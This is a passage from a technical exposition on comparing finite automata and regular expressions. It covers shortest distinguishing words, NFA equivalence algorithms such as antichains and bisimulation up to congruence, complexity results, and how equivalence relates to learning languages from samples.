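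A search that tests whether one language contains the other has to check words longer than m + n − 2. For example, let P accept the words with an odd number of a's, and let Q accept the words that end in an unbroken run of a's of odd length. Each needs two states. They differ on ab, a word of length 2 + 2 − 2 that P accepts and Q rejects. But a search for a word that Q accepts and P rejects has to go further. The only words of length at most 2 that Q accepts are a and ba, and P accepts both. The shortest counterexample is aba, which has length 3.

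*Length of the Shortest Word in the Intersection of Regular Languages* (2009) proves that for all m and n, there are DFAs with m and n states over a two-letter alphabet whose shortest common word has length mn − 1. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of the second DFA makes that word the shortest one that the first accepts and the second rejects. Testing containment for two 50-state DFAs may therefore require a word of 2,499 letters, while testing equivalence never requires one longer than 98.

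### What testing every word costs

There are 2^(2n−1) − 1 words of length at most 2n − 2 over a two-letter alphabet. Each extra state multiplies this number by about four.

| States in each machine | Length to test | Words over two letters | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 127 | 16 |
| 10 | 18 | 524,287 | 100 |
| 20 | 38 | about 550 billion | 400 |
| 30 | 58 | about 5.8 × 10^17 | 900 |

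At a million words per second, the test takes about half a second for 10 states, more than six days for 20 and about 18,000 years for 30. A third letter raises the number of words for 10 states to about 581 million.

A weaker bound leaves far more words to check. An earlier learning algorithm by Roy and colleagues, which Bordais and Neider set out to improve, relied on the n² bound. For 10 states and a two-letter alphabet, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 words within that bound of 100 letters. Straubing and Weil call checking every word up to the n² bound a "terrible algorithm" and use refinement instead.

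Testing a sample of the words can easily miss the difference. Suppose that the two machines with n = 10 also read a letter b, which leaves every state unchanged. Only the number of a's in a word then matters, and the machines first differ at 18 a's, so the word of 18 a's is the only one of the 524,287 words of length at most 18 that distinguishes them. If b instead has the same effect as a, all 262,144 words of length 18 distinguish them. A random word of length 18 is therefore certain to distinguish the second pair of machines but has a 1 in 262,144 chance of distinguishing the first, although both pairs have the same number of states and the same shortest distinguishing length.

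A program can count the distinguishing words without listing them. Bordais and Neider use a recurrence to count the words of each length that a DFA accepts, and the same recurrence works on the product machine:

1. Give the pair of start states the count 1 and every other pair the count 0.
2. For each further letter of length, replace the count of every pair by the sum of the old counts of the pairs with an arrow into it, adding a pair's count once for each such arrow.
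3. At each length, add up the counts of the conflict pairs. The result is the number of distinguishing words of that length.

For two 10-state machines, the recurrence takes 18 rounds over at most 100 pairs of states. It works only for deterministic machines, because a nondeterministic machine can have several runs on one word, and the recurrence would count each of them.

### Machines with an unknown number of states

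Edward Moore's 1956 paper, the source of the oldest refinement method, is about experiments on sequential machines. The experimenter feeds letters to a machine and observes its output without seeing its states. A multiple experiment uses several copies of the machine, all starting in the same state.

Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, quotes Moore's second theorem, which states that for any machine and any multiple experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although a further experiment can tell them apart from the original. Moore concluded that no experiment can identify "a completely unknown machine" among all sequential machines. As Fields explains the proof, the transitions an experimenter has observed could be the complete table of one machine or part of the table of a larger one. Observations can therefore establish a minimum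 number of states for a machine, but never a maximum.

A known limit on the number of states removes the difficulty. Without one, the m + n − 2 bound still gives a minimum size for any undetected alternative. If a DFA with m states agrees with an unknown DFA on every word of length up to N but the two are inequivalent, their shortest distinguishing word has at least N + 1 letters, so the unknown DFA has at least N + 3 − m states. For example, if machine A, which has four states, agrees with an unknown DFA on all words of length up to 20, the unknown DFA either defines the same language or has at least 19 states. Longer tests raise this minimum but never rule out every larger machine.

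### Typical machines

The 2n − 2 bound describes the worst case. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Janis Barzdin proved in their 1973 book *Finite Automata: Behavior and Synthesis* that much shorter words are enough for almost all automata.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that each state of two machines accepts with probability 1/2, independently. There are 15 words of length at most 3 over two letters. If they all lead to different states, the chance that the machines agree on all of them is 1 in 2^15, or 1 in 32,768. For the 31 words of length at most 4, it is about 1 in 2 billion. A search would examine two pairs of states on average to find a conflict, which is close to the 2.6 pairs that Almeida and colleagues measured for random machines with 50 states and two letters.

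The calculation is valid only if the words lead to many different states and each state accepts or rejects at random. Neither is true of machines A and B, which are counters with a single rejecting state. They differ only by an ordinary off-by-one error in the reset, and when the machines have n states, the shortest word that distinguishes them has length 2n − 2.

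## Comparing nondeterministic automata and regular expressions

The procedures for DFAs follow pairs of states, because a DFA is in exactly one state after each word. The runs of an NFA on one word may end in several states, so comparing two NFAs means following pairs of sets of states. An NFA with 50 states has 2^50 such sets, about 10^15, and the practical methods differ mainly in how few of them they have to examine.

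Methods for comparing NFAs also work for regular expressions, because a program can turn an expression into an NFA with one state for each occurrence of a letter, plus a start state. Each state except the start state stands for the occurrence that matched the last input letter, and its arrows lead to the occurrences that can match next. The expression `(a|b)*ab(a|b)*` contains six letters, counting repeats, so its NFA has seven states.

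### The subset construction

Rabin and Scott proved that every NFA has an equivalent DFA using the subset construction, in which each DFA state is a set of NFA states.

1. The start state of the DFA is the set that contains only the NFA's start state.
2. From a set X, the letter a leads to the set of all states that have an a-arrow from some member of X.
3. A set accepts if at least one of its members accepts.

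For example, Moore's four-state NFA accepts the words whose third letter from the end is a b. On the word abaa, the DFA built from it goes through the sets {1}, {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. It accepts the word because the last set contains state 4, the NFA's accepting state. State 2 is in the set if the last letter read was a b, state 3 if the second-to-last was, and state 4 if the third-to-last was. State 1 is always in the set and any combination of the other three can join it, so eight sets are reachable.

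For the language defined by the nth letter from the end, the NFA has n + 1 states and the smallest DFA has 2^n. Any two different words of length n differ at some position. Adding the same letters to the end of both can make that position the nth from the end, so that one extended word is in the language and the other isn't. The DFA must therefore be in a different state after each of the 2^n words. For n = 30, the NFA has 31 states and the DFA has more than a billion.

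### A difference that first appears at length 210

The blow-up also affects how long a distinguishing word can be. Consider an 18-state NFA over {a} with a rejecting start state and four cycles of lengths 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first a can lead into any of the cycles. After L letters, the run in the cycle of length p is at position L mod p, and every position accepts except 0. The NFA therefore accepts every nonempty word except those whose length is a multiple of 2·3·5·7 = 210.

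The smallest positive length divisible by all four cycle lengths is 210, so this NFA first differs from a two-state machine for "all non-empty words" on words of 210 letters. Two 18-state DFAs with different languages must differ on some word of at most 34 letters. That bound doesn't apply to the NFA's 18 states, because the minimal DFA for its language is a cycle of 210 states. Adding cycles of lengths 11 and 13 gives an NFA with 42 states and moves the first difference to length 30,030.

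The subset construction also gives an upper bound. It turns an NFA with n states into a DFA with at most 2^n states, counting the empty set. By the M + N − 2 bound for DFAs, two inequivalent NFAs with n states each therefore differ on some word of length at most 2^n + 2^n − 2 = 2^(n+1) − 2. For n = 18, this is 524,286. (Both DFAs contain the empty set, which always rejects, so the bound could be one lower.)

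Over larger alphabets, the shortest distinguishing word can be exponentially long. In *On shortest products for nonnegative matrix mortality*, Ryzhikov (2024) constructed, for every n, an NFA with n states and n letters for which the shortest word that cannot be read in full from any state has 2^n − 1 letters. If every state is both a start state and accepting, this is the shortest word the NFA rejects, so no shorter word distinguishes the NFA from a one-state automaton that accepts every word. This length equals the bound for comparing a DFA with 2^n states to a DFA with one state.

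The construction is a binary counter. Each state stands for a binary digit, which is 1 if some run can be in that state. The right letter lowers the number by one, and a wrong letter never lowers it. With three states, the counter goes from 111 down to 000 in seven letters. Ryzhikov's lower bounds for smaller alphabets are weaker but still exponential, at 2^((n−4)/2) for three letters and 2^((n−2)/3) for two.

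### Building only some of the sets

The simplest way to save work is to determinise on the fly. The program runs the pair search or Hopcroft–Karp on sets of states and computes each set only when the search reaches it. If the languages differ on a short word, the program stops after a few sets, but if they are the same, this method may save nothing. Bonchi and Pous (2013) point out in *Checking NFA equivalence with bisimulations up to congruence* that when the two NFAs share no states, Hopcroft–Karp must visit every reachable set before it can answer "equivalent".

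Antichain algorithms avoid some of those sets. According to *On the Use of Quasiorders in Formal Language Theory* (2020), Wulf and colleagues introduced them in 2006 to test whether an automaton accepts every word, and adapted them to test whether one language contains another. To test whether Q accepts every word that P accepts, the algorithm stores pairs (p, Y), where p is one state that P can reach on some word and Y is the set of all states that Q can reach on the same word. If p is accepting and no state in Y is, then P accepts the word but Q does not.

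If the algorithm has a pair (p, {1, 2}) and then meets (p, {1, 2, 5}), it can drop the pair with the larger set. Any word that Q rejects from {1, 2, 5} it also rejects from {1, 2}, so any difference that can be found from the larger set can also be found from the smaller one. If the smaller set arrives later, it replaces the larger one. The sets that remain for each p form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another. Testing equivalence this way takes two runs, one to check inclusion in each direction.

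### Bisimulation up to congruence

Bonchi and Pous's method extends Hopcroft–Karp and tests equivalence directly. An NFA accepts a word from the union of two sets of states exactly when it accepts the word from at least one of them. So if X₁ is equivalent to Y₁ and X₂ to Y₂, then X₁ ∪ X₂ is equivalent to Y₁ ∪ Y₂, and the search can skip that pair.

Bonchi and Pous give an example with two NFAs over the alphabet {a}. In one, x leads to y, y leads to z, and z leads to both x and y. In the other, u leads to both v and w, v leads to w, and w leads to u. If y and v are the accepting states, then the NFAs, started from x and u respectively, both accept words of every length except 0 and 2.

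| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. ({x}, {u}) | both reject: record the pair |
| 2. ({y}, {v, w}) | both accept: record the pair |
| 3. ({z}, {u, w}) | both reject: record the pair |
| 4. ({x, y}, {u, v, w}) | the union of pairs 1 and 2: skip it; the queue is empty |

The method records three pairs and returns "equivalent". Hopcroft–Karp would also record pair 4, then ({y, z}, {u, v, w}) and ({x, y, z}, {u, v, w}), six in total.

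To test whether a pair (X, Y) follows from the known pairs, a program enlarges X by treating each known pair (P, Q) as a rule. If the set contains P, the program adds Q, and if it contains Q, the program adds P. It repeats this until nothing changes, then does the same for Y. The pair follows exactly when the two enlarged sets are equal. In the example, {x, y} grows to include u, then v and w, and then z, because it now contains {u, w}. The set {u, v, w} also grows to all six states. With r known pairs and n states, a test takes at most about r²n steps.

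A bisimulation is a set of pairs in which the two members of each pair agree on acceptance and every letter leads from a pair to a pair in the set. In a bisimulation up to congruence, the next pair only has to follow from the recorded pairs by swapping sides, chaining (if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z) or taking unions. The proof that this is safe adds a step for unions to the Hopcroft–Karp proof. A union accepts if either part does, and a letter leads from a union to the union of the next sets.

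Using chaining and unions together can save an exponential amount of work. In a family of examples from Bonchi and Pous, the first NFA can start in x or y. From x it accepts words whose nth letter from the end is a, and from y words whose nth letter from the end is b. The second NFA starts in z and accepts every word of at least n letters, so the two are equivalent. The subset construction for the first NFA must track the last n letters, and Hopcroft–Karp records 2^(n+1) − 1 pairs. The antichain method needs the same number of pairs in one of its two directions.

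Bisimulation up to congruence records 2n + 1 pairs. After the letter a, the first NFA can be in {x, y, x₁}, and after b in {x, y, y₁}. The second NFA is in {z, z₁} in both cases, so {x, y, x₁} and {x, y, y₁} are equivalent. This makes x₁ and y₁ interchangeable in any set that contains x and y, so the search no longer has to keep track of which letter it read. For n = 20, it records 41 pairs, compared with 2,097,151 for Hopcroft–Karp.

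The method also works on regular expressions without first building an NFA. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) uses it to prove that `(a|b)*` and `(a*b)*a*` define the same language. Both expressions accept the empty word. In `(a|b)*`, the words that can follow an `a` or a `b` are those of `(a|b)*` itself. In `(a*b)*a*`, the words that can follow a `b` are those of `(a*b)*a*`. The words that can follow an `a` are those of `a*b(a*b)*a*|a*`, which the standard laws for regular expressions simplify to `(a*b)*a*`. Each letter leads back to the original pair of expressions, so there are no other pairs to check.

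### Published speed-ups

Bonchi and Pous compared the methods on 1,000 random NFAs of each size over a two-letter alphabet. They started each comparison from two different states of the same NFA and gave the NFAs no accepting states, so that no method could stop early by finding a difference. The table shows the results for 100 states.

| Method | Median time (s) | Longest time (s) | Median pairs | Most pairs |
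|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcroft–Karp on the fly | 0.373 | 5.660 | 58,454 | 471,727 |
| Antichains | 0.003 | 36.990 | 204 | 48,059 |
| Up to congruence | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 36 | 70 |

The congruence method's gain over antichains is largest in the worst cases. Antichains were faster than Hopcroft–Karp on a typical NFA but took more than six times as long on their slowest one. With 1,000 states, the antichain program ran out of memory on some NFAs, while the congruence method never took more than 0.093 seconds. The congruence program was in OCaml and the antichain library in C++, so comparing the numbers of pairs is fairer than comparing the times.

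The test set favours the congruence method in one respect. Both sides of each comparison used the same NFA and so shared all their states, which lets the method chain pairs together. Bonchi and Pous show that the congruence and antichain methods are equivalent for testing whether one language contains another when the NFAs have no states in common.

They also tested inclusion on pairs of separate NFAs from the automatic verification of programs, such as a bubble sort and a producer–consumer system. Both methods first computed which states simulate others. A state y simulates x if y accepts whenever x does and, for every move x can make, y has a move on the same letter to a state that simulates the one x reached. If y simulates x, then {x, y} is equivalent to {y}, and the congruence method can chain such equivalences. When the inclusion held, the median time was 0.015 seconds for the congruence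 method and 0.079 seconds for the antichain method. When it did not hold, the medians were 0.001 and 0.012 seconds. These times exclude the simulation step.

These figures leave out the easiest cases. In *Hacking Nondeterminism with Induction and Coinduction*, a later article on the same work, Bonchi and Pous report that simulation alone settled 368 of the 546 inclusions that held. Simulation helped far less with the random NFAs, in which hardly any state simulates another.

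### Why the problem is PSPACE-complete

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The nondeterministic program that guesses a distinguishing word for two DFAs also works for NFAs. It stores a set of states for each machine instead of a single state, and for NFAs with n states each, its counter goes up to 2^(n+1) − 2. For two 18-state NFAs, the sets and the counter take 55 bits in total. Any such program can be made deterministic by roughly squaring its memory, so NFA equivalence is in PSPACE.

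The practical methods can need more than polynomial memory. Bonchi and Pous note that Hopcroft–Karp, antichains and their own method all store the pairs they have visited, and in the worst case there are exponentially many. The standard PSPACE method doesn't store these pairs, but it has to go through all words up to the length bound, so it takes exponential time on every pair of equivalent NFAs.

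Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1972 that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Their reduction starts from an input and any program that uses at most s memory cells. A run of the program can be written as one word that lists the contents of all s cells at each step, with a separator after each list. One cell in each list also shows the program's current position and internal state.

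The reduction then builds a regular expression for all words that are not valid runs ending in "yes". Stockmeyer's *The Complexity of Decision Problems in Automata Theory and Logic* introduces the technique with a much simpler language, the repetitions of 01. A word over {0, 1} is outside this language exactly when it begins with 1, ends with 0, or contains 00 or 11. The expression `1(0|1)*|(0|1)*0|(0|1)*(00|11)(0|1)*` describes these words.

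For runs of a program, a word can also begin wrong, end wrong or move wrong:

- It begins wrong if the first list doesn't match the input.
- It ends wrong if the last list doesn't show the answer "yes".
- It moves wrong if some cell's new content breaks the program's rules. The new content depends only on the cell's old content and that of its two neighbours. The expression therefore looks for three symbols in a row, then exactly s − 1 arbitrary symbols, then a symbol that the rules don't allow there.

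Each program has a fixed number of symbol combinations to list, so the expression's length grows in proportion to s. The expression describes all words exactly when the program doesn't answer "yes" on that input. A fast test for whether a regular expression describes all words would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in PSPACE have no fast algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

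### Squaring and complement

Adding operations to regular expressions makes them shorter and the equivalence problem harder. With squaring, for example, E² means E followed by E. Ten nested squarings of `(a|b)` describe all words of exactly 1,024 letters, for which an NFA needs 1,025 states. The reduction above uses an expression that skips s − 1 symbols. Squaring lets a short expression skip exponentially many symbols, so it can check the runs of a program with exponentially many memory cells. Stockmeyer proved that any algorithm for equivalence of these expressions needs exponential memory. Unlike the PSPACE result, this lower bound doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

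Complement, which describes all words that an expression doesn't, makes comparison much harder. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states is enough to complement a DFA, but it can give the wrong language for an NFA, because a word can have both accepting and rejecting runs. The standard method therefore determinises the NFA first. If the result becomes part of a larger expression that is itself complemented, the program has to determinise again, so each nested complement can add another exponential. Starting from 10 states, two rounds can produce up to 2^1,024 states, a number with 309 digits.

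Stockmeyer proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Even for star-free expressions, which use only union, concatenation and complement, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time or memory needed. The problem is still decidable, because determinising from the inside out always finishes.

### Unambiguous automata

An NFA is unambiguous if no word has more than one accepting run. Moore's NFA is an example, because a run accepts only if it leaves state 1 exactly three letters before the end. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2025) recall in *Languages of Boundedly-Ambiguous Vector Addition Systems with States* that equivalence of unambiguous NFAs can be decided in polynomial time, even though such NFAs can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent DFA.

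This is because a program can count runs instead of following sets of states. For each word, it lists how many runs end in each state of the two machines. Reading a letter applies a fixed linear map to this list. The sum over the first machine's accepting states minus the sum over the second's is the difference between their numbers of accepting runs. If both machines are unambiguous, this difference is 0 exactly when they agree on the word.

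Linear algebra then limits the search. If a word's list is a linear combination of lists already seen, neither that word nor any extension of it can reveal anything new. For machines with m and n states, each list has m + n entries, so at most m + n lists can be linearly independent. The program therefore keeps at most m + n words, none longer than m + n − 1. If the two machines differ, they differ on a word of at most that length.

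In Bonchi and Pous's exponential family, both NFAs are unambiguous. For n = 20, they have 63 states in total, so we can decide whether they are equivalent by comparing their numbers of accepting runs on at most 63 words. The 18-state NFA with four cycles is ambiguous because it has four accepting runs on the word a. For ambiguous NFAs, equal run counts still prove equivalence, but unequal counts do not prove that the languages differ, because two NFAs can accept the same word with different numbers of runs.

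### Tools and time-outs

Bonchi and Pous published their program with a web page where users can test their own automata. For antichains, they used the C++ library libvata, which they considered the most efficient implementation available at the time. The congruence method tends to do best on NFAs with many arrows and few letters, while antichains tend to do best on most others. One can also shrink the NFAs before comparing them. In the tests in *Efficient reduction of nondeterministic automata with application to language inclusion testing* (2017), this was often slower than either method, but could be faster when the other methods had to store a very large number of pairs.

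A regular expression over Unicode text may have an alphabet of 65,536 letters, and a program that tries every letter from each pair of sets wastes most of its time. Pous (2014), in *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests*, stores the transitions as decision diagrams, which group letters that lead to the same set. In his example with eight letters, the ordinary algorithm adds eight pairs to the queue at the first step, and the symbolic one adds three.

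*A Symbolic Decision Procedure for Symbolic Alternating Finite Automata* (D'Antoni, Kincaid and Wang, 2016) combined grouped letters with bisimulation up to congruence. Its automata can also require several runs to succeed at once, so they represent intersections without multiplying states. On real regular expressions, the program took milliseconds to prove statements such as "the intersection of these three equals the intersection of those two", in cases where the classic method hadn't finished after 20 seconds. On more than 40,000 test problems, including temporal logic formulas, it was often faster than existing tools.

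A time-out is most likely when the languages are the same and the automata have to track many recent letters. For example, the minimal DFA for `(a|b)*a(a|b){30}` has 2^31 states, and each increase of the repetition count by one doubles that number. Nested complements also make a time-out more likely, as do high repetition counts, because the program usually has to write the repetitions out. Memory often runs out before time does, since all the fast methods store the pairs they have visited.

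If a program that runs Hopcroft–Karp on sets with a queue times out, it can still report the last word length it finished, and the languages agree on every word up to that length. On the 18-state NFA with four cycles, a run that stopped after length 200 would report agreement up to that length, although the first difference is at length 210.

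## From an equivalence test to a bound on training length, and back

For both DFAs and NFAs, the numbers of states limit how long a shortest distinguishing word can be. Chen and colleagues proved that a program can calculate such a limit from the sizes of the descriptions whenever equivalence is decidable for that kind of description. They also proved the converse, that any limit calculated this way gives a method for deciding equivalence. A learner needs words of the same length to be sure of its target, so equivalence is decidable exactly when one can calculate in advance how long the training words must be.

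### Conditions and definition

The theorem assumes three things about the descriptions:

- Every description gives a procedure that halts with yes or no on every word.
- Every description has a size that a program can calculate, and only finitely many descriptions have any given size.
- A program can list all descriptions in order of size.

If size means the length of the text, the last two conditions hold automatically. They also hold for DFAs over a fixed alphabet if size means the number of states and every table follows the same format. Texts that don't describe a DFA also need a size, which can be their length.

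The length complexity at c is the smallest N such that whenever two descriptions of size at most c define different languages, some word of length at most N belongs to only one of the languages. For DFAs with at most c states, it is 2c − 2. It is finite for every c, whatever the encoding, because there are finitely many pairs of descriptions of size at most c. Each pair that defines different languages has a shortest word on which they differ, and N is the length of the longest of these words.

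The argument fails if infinitely many descriptions have the same size. Suppose we measured the size of a DFA by its number of accepting states. For every k, some DFA of size 1 would then accept only the word of k a's. No bound on word length is enough to tell all these DFAs apart, so the length complexity at 1 would be infinite, even though equivalence of DFAs is decidable.

A word counts as a difference if exactly one of the two descriptions accepts it. If only words that the first accepts and the second rejects counted, the number would concern containment instead of equivalence. For DFAs over two letters it would rise from 2c − 2 to c² − 1, and the theorem would be false. Deterministic pushdown automata, which are DFAs with a stack, would be a counterexample. Their equivalence is decidable, but no algorithm can decide whether one of their languages contains another, and a computable one-sided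 bound would provide such an algorithm.

### The theorem and its proof

Under the three conditions, equivalence is decidable if and only if some program computes, for every c, an upper bound on the length complexity at c.

Suppose first that a program decides equivalence. The following procedure calculates the length complexity at c.

1. List all descriptions of size at most c. The list is complete when the first larger description appears.
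2. Run the decision program on every pair and drop the pairs that are equivalent.
3. For each remaining pair, run both descriptions on all words in order of length until they disagree, and note the length of that word.
4. Return the largest length noted, or 0 if no pairs remain.

Step 3 always ends, because step 2 has removed the equivalent pairs, on which the search would run forever.

For DFAs over {a} with at most four states, step 1 lists 4,330 transition tables if the start state always comes first. They make about 9.4 million pairs but define only 48 different languages, and the longest search in step 3 ends at length 6. Adding a second letter raises the counts to 1,054,474 tables and about 556 billion pairs. The procedure proves that a program can calculate the number, but a formula such as 2c − 2 is far more useful when one exists.

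Now suppose instead that a program F calculates a bound for every c. The following procedure decides whether descriptions p and q are equivalent.

1. Let c be the larger of the two sizes.
2. Run p and q on every word of length at most F(c).
3. If they disagree on any word, answer "different". Otherwise answer "equivalent".

The procedure halts because there are finitely many words to try and both descriptions halt on each. If it answers "different", it has found a word that distinguishes the two languages. The answer "equivalent" is correct because any two different languages with descriptions of size at most c disagree on some word of length at most F(c).

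Making F(c) far larger than necessary slows the procedure but never causes a wrong answer. If F(c) is too small, the procedure can declare different languages equivalent.

Running the two procedures one after the other turns any computable bound, however loose, into the exact length complexity. The bound gives a program that decides equivalence, and that program gives the exact number. Whether a bound is computable doesn't depend on how size is measured, because the equivalence problem doesn't involve size. If there is a computable bound when size means the number of states, there is also one when size means text length, though the numbers are different.

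### A finite number that no program can calculate

For any single c, some program prints the length complexity at c, just as for any one pair of descriptions, some program prints the right answer. The theorem is about one program that gives a correct bound for every c.

Even without a way to decide equivalence, a program can approach the length complexity from below. It compares all descriptions of size at most c on words of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and records the greatest length at which any pair has first differed. This record eventually reaches the length complexity and stays there. But some pairs will still agree on every word tested, and we cannot tell whether they are equivalent or will differ on a longer word.

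Context-free grammars are in this position because their equivalence problem is undecidable. Their length complexity is finite for every c, but no computable function bounds it. For any computable function g, it exceeds g(c) for infinitely many c, since if it did so for only finitely many, adding a large enough constant to g would give a computable bound.

### The minimum-complexity learner

The minimum-complexity learner takes a labelled sample, goes through the descriptions in order of increasing size and returns the first one that agrees with every label. If the target language has a description, the learner always halts, because at worst it reaches that description. If size means text length, this is the minimum description length method that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978.

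Let N be the length complexity at c, and suppose that the target has a description of size at most c. Given the complete sample up to length N or longer, the learner returns a description no larger than the target's, so its size is also at most c. This description agrees with the target on all words up to length N, so by the definition of N it defines the target language. Chen and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee success from words shorter than N.

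If the sample stops at some length below N, two descriptions of size at most c define different languages but agree on every word in the sample. A learner receives the same data whichever of the two is the target, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. This is true even if the learner has unlimited computing power and knows c. If the learner can make random choices, it is still right with probability at most 1/2 for at least one of the two targets.

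The minimum-complexity learner is optimal only in the worst case over targets of a given size. For example, a learner that always returns machine A needs no data when A is the target, but it fails on every other target. The minimum-complexity learner doesn't use c to choose its answer, but its user needs c to know what sample length is enough.

### Identifying machine A

Machine A, from the first section, is a cycle of four states over {a} in which only the last state rejects. Suppose a learner receives complete samples of its language, and the target is known to have a DFA with at most four states. Of the 48 languages that have such a DFA, 24 fit the label of the empty word, 12 fit the labels of all words up to length 1, and 5 fit those up to length 2. These labels are all "accept", so the minimum-complexity learner returns the one-state machine that accepts everything.

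The shortest word that the target rejects is aaa. The four states that a machine passes through while reading it are 3, 2, 1 and 0 letters away from the first rejection, so they must all be different. If the machine has at most four states, only the destination of the arrow from state 3 is undetermined.

| Arrow from state 3 leads to | Rejected lengths | Length of the word that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
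| state 0 (machine A) | 3, 7, 11, … | none |
| state 1 (machine B) | 3, 6, 9, … | 6 |
| state 2 | 3, 5, 7, … | 5 |
| state 3 | 3, 4, 5, … | 4 |

The complete samples up to lengths 3, 4, 5 and 6 therefore leave four, three, two and one candidates. The four machines have the same size, so what the learner returns before length 6 depends on the order of its list. It is right from length 3 on if machine A comes first, but wrong until length 6 if machine B does.

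Chen and colleagues also give a learner for DFAs that builds the machine directly from the sample. For every word of at most c letters, it records the label of each string formed by adding a continuation of at most c − 2 letters to that word. Words with the same record lead to the same state. For machine A, with c = 4, the continuations have 0, 1 or 2 letters.

| Word | Label with 0 more letters | With 1 more | With 2 more |
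|---|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | accept | accept |
| a | accept | accept | reject |
| aa | accept | reject | accept |
| aaa | reject | accept | accept |
| aaaa | accept | accept | accept |

The first four records differ, so there are four states. The record of aaaa is the same as that of the empty word, so the arrow from state 3 leads back to state 0. The last entry in the record of aaaa is the label of the word of six a's. Without that label, the record would match that of the word a equally well, and the result could be machine B.

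If the limit rises to five states, the sample up to length 6 no longer identifies machine A, because two other languages also fit it. One has a five-state DFA that rejects only the word of three a's, and the other has a cycle of five states that rejects words of length 3, 8, 13 and so on. Both accept the word of seven a's, which A rejects, so a sample up to length 7 is enough to identify A. Other targets with five states need words of length 8, the general bound for c = 5.

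With no limit on the number of states, no finite sample can prove that machine A is correct, because a larger machine can always match A's labels on the whole sample and differ on a later string. The minimum-complexity learner still returns A from length 6 on.

### Identification in the limit

In *Language identification in the limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive labelled words one at a time and make a guess after each one. A learner identifies the target in the limit if its guesses eventually settle on one correct description, whether or not anyone can tell when that has happened. A labelled sequence in which every word eventually appears is usually called an *informant*. *Learning from Informants* (2018) notes that Gold called an informant "methodical" if it goes through the words in a fixed order. Complete samples of increasing length are stages of a methodical informant,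 and Chen and colleagues consider only these samples, but Gold required a learner to succeed whatever the order.

If a program can list the descriptions and each description halts on every word, a simple learner works for the whole class. It always guesses the first description on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Suppose the target's first description is number k. Each earlier description defines a different language, so it disagrees with the target on at least one word. At most k − 1 labelled words are therefore enough to rule out all the earlier descriptions. Once those words have appeared, the learner guesses number k and never changes its guess, because number k agrees with every label.

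This proof doesn't require comparing two descriptions, so it works whether or not equivalence is decidable. Regular languages and context-free languages are both identifiable in the limit from labelled words. If equivalence is decidable, we can also calculate, from a bound on the target's size, when the learner can stop.

The class of all decidable languages does not meet the conditions, because no encoding describes every language in it. Given any encoding, we can list its descriptions and all words in order, and define the language that contains word i exactly when description i rejects it. A program can decide membership in this language, but the language differs from every language on the list, so it has no description in the encoding. Gold proved that the class of all decidable languages is not identifiable in the limit, even from labelled words.

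The labels matter as well, because a learner that receives only words in the language can't identify any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The regular languages are such a class. A teacher can present the infinite language slowly, repeating the words shown so far until the learner guesses the finite language that consists of them, then adding a new word. This makes the learner change its guess infinitely often.

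Identification in the limit gives no rate of progress, but a rate is possible when labelled examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every word some chance of appearing. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that a learner can then identify any countable collection of languages with a probability of error that falls exponentially with the number of examples. No faster rate is possible for any nontrivial collection. The constants in the exponential depend on the target and the distribution, so someone who doesn't know the target can't use the rate to work out how many examples are enough.

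### Finite identification

Gold also defined a stricter goal, finite identification. The learner may wait any length of time, but it makes only one guess, which must be right. In the version for complete samples, it outputs "pass" until it guesses.

The class of all finite languages fails this test. Suppose the target is the empty language and the learner commits to an answer after seeing the labels of all words up to some length N. A language whose only word has N + 1 letters gives the same sample, so the learner would wrongly identify that language as empty. The same happens for every finite target, because adding one long word always gives another finite language. In general, according to de Jongh and Vargas Sandoval's *Finite identification with positive and with complete data*, a class is finitely identifiable from labelled words only if each of its languages has finitely many one-word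 extensions in the class.

For some infinite classes, a learner can be certain of its answer after a finite sample. One example is the class that contains, for each k ≥ 1, the language of all words over {a} with fewer than k letters. The first rejected word in a complete sample has length k, so it identifies the language. This no longer works if the class also contains the language of all words over {a}, because no word is rejected when that language is the target, and the learner would wait forever.

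Each target must therefore have a finite sample that distinguishes it from every other language in the class. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) proves more generally that a class is finitely identifiable exactly when every candidate has a finite set of observations that no other candidate fits. Chen and colleagues likewise state that their version of finite identification is possible exactly when, for every target, some complete sample fits no other language in the class. For a learner that must be a computer program, this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

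The halting problem gives a counterexample. The class contains two descriptions for each program i in a numbering of all computer programs. The plain description defines the language that contains only the word "i,0". The extended one defines the same language, plus the word "i,t" if program i halts after exactly t steps. A program can decide membership by running program i for t steps. Each language can also be identified from a finite sample. The label of "i,0" identifies i, and if program i halts after t steps, the label of "i,t" shows which of the two languages it is. If program i never halts, the two descriptions define the same language, so a test for equivalence would solve the halting problem.

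Suppose a program could finitely identify this class. We could give it longer and longer samples of the plain language for i until it answered, at some length N. If program i halted so late that the word "i,t" was longer than N, the extended language would fit the same sample, and the answer would be wrong for it. We could therefore decide whether program i ever halts by running it for the finitely many values of t whose words are no longer than N. No program can decide this for every i, so no program can finitely identify the class. This is why the characterisation that de Jongh and Vargas Sandoval credit to Mukouchi, and to Lange and Zeugmann, requires an algorithm that produces a singling-out sample for each description.

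Finite identification by a program implies that equivalence is decidable. We can compare p and q by giving the learner samples of p until it answers at some length N. If q agrees with p on all words up to length N, the learner would give the same answer for q. That answer must be correct for both, so p and q are equivalent. The converse fails for DFAs, which have a decidable equivalence problem but can describe every finite language.

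### How a size limit restores certainty

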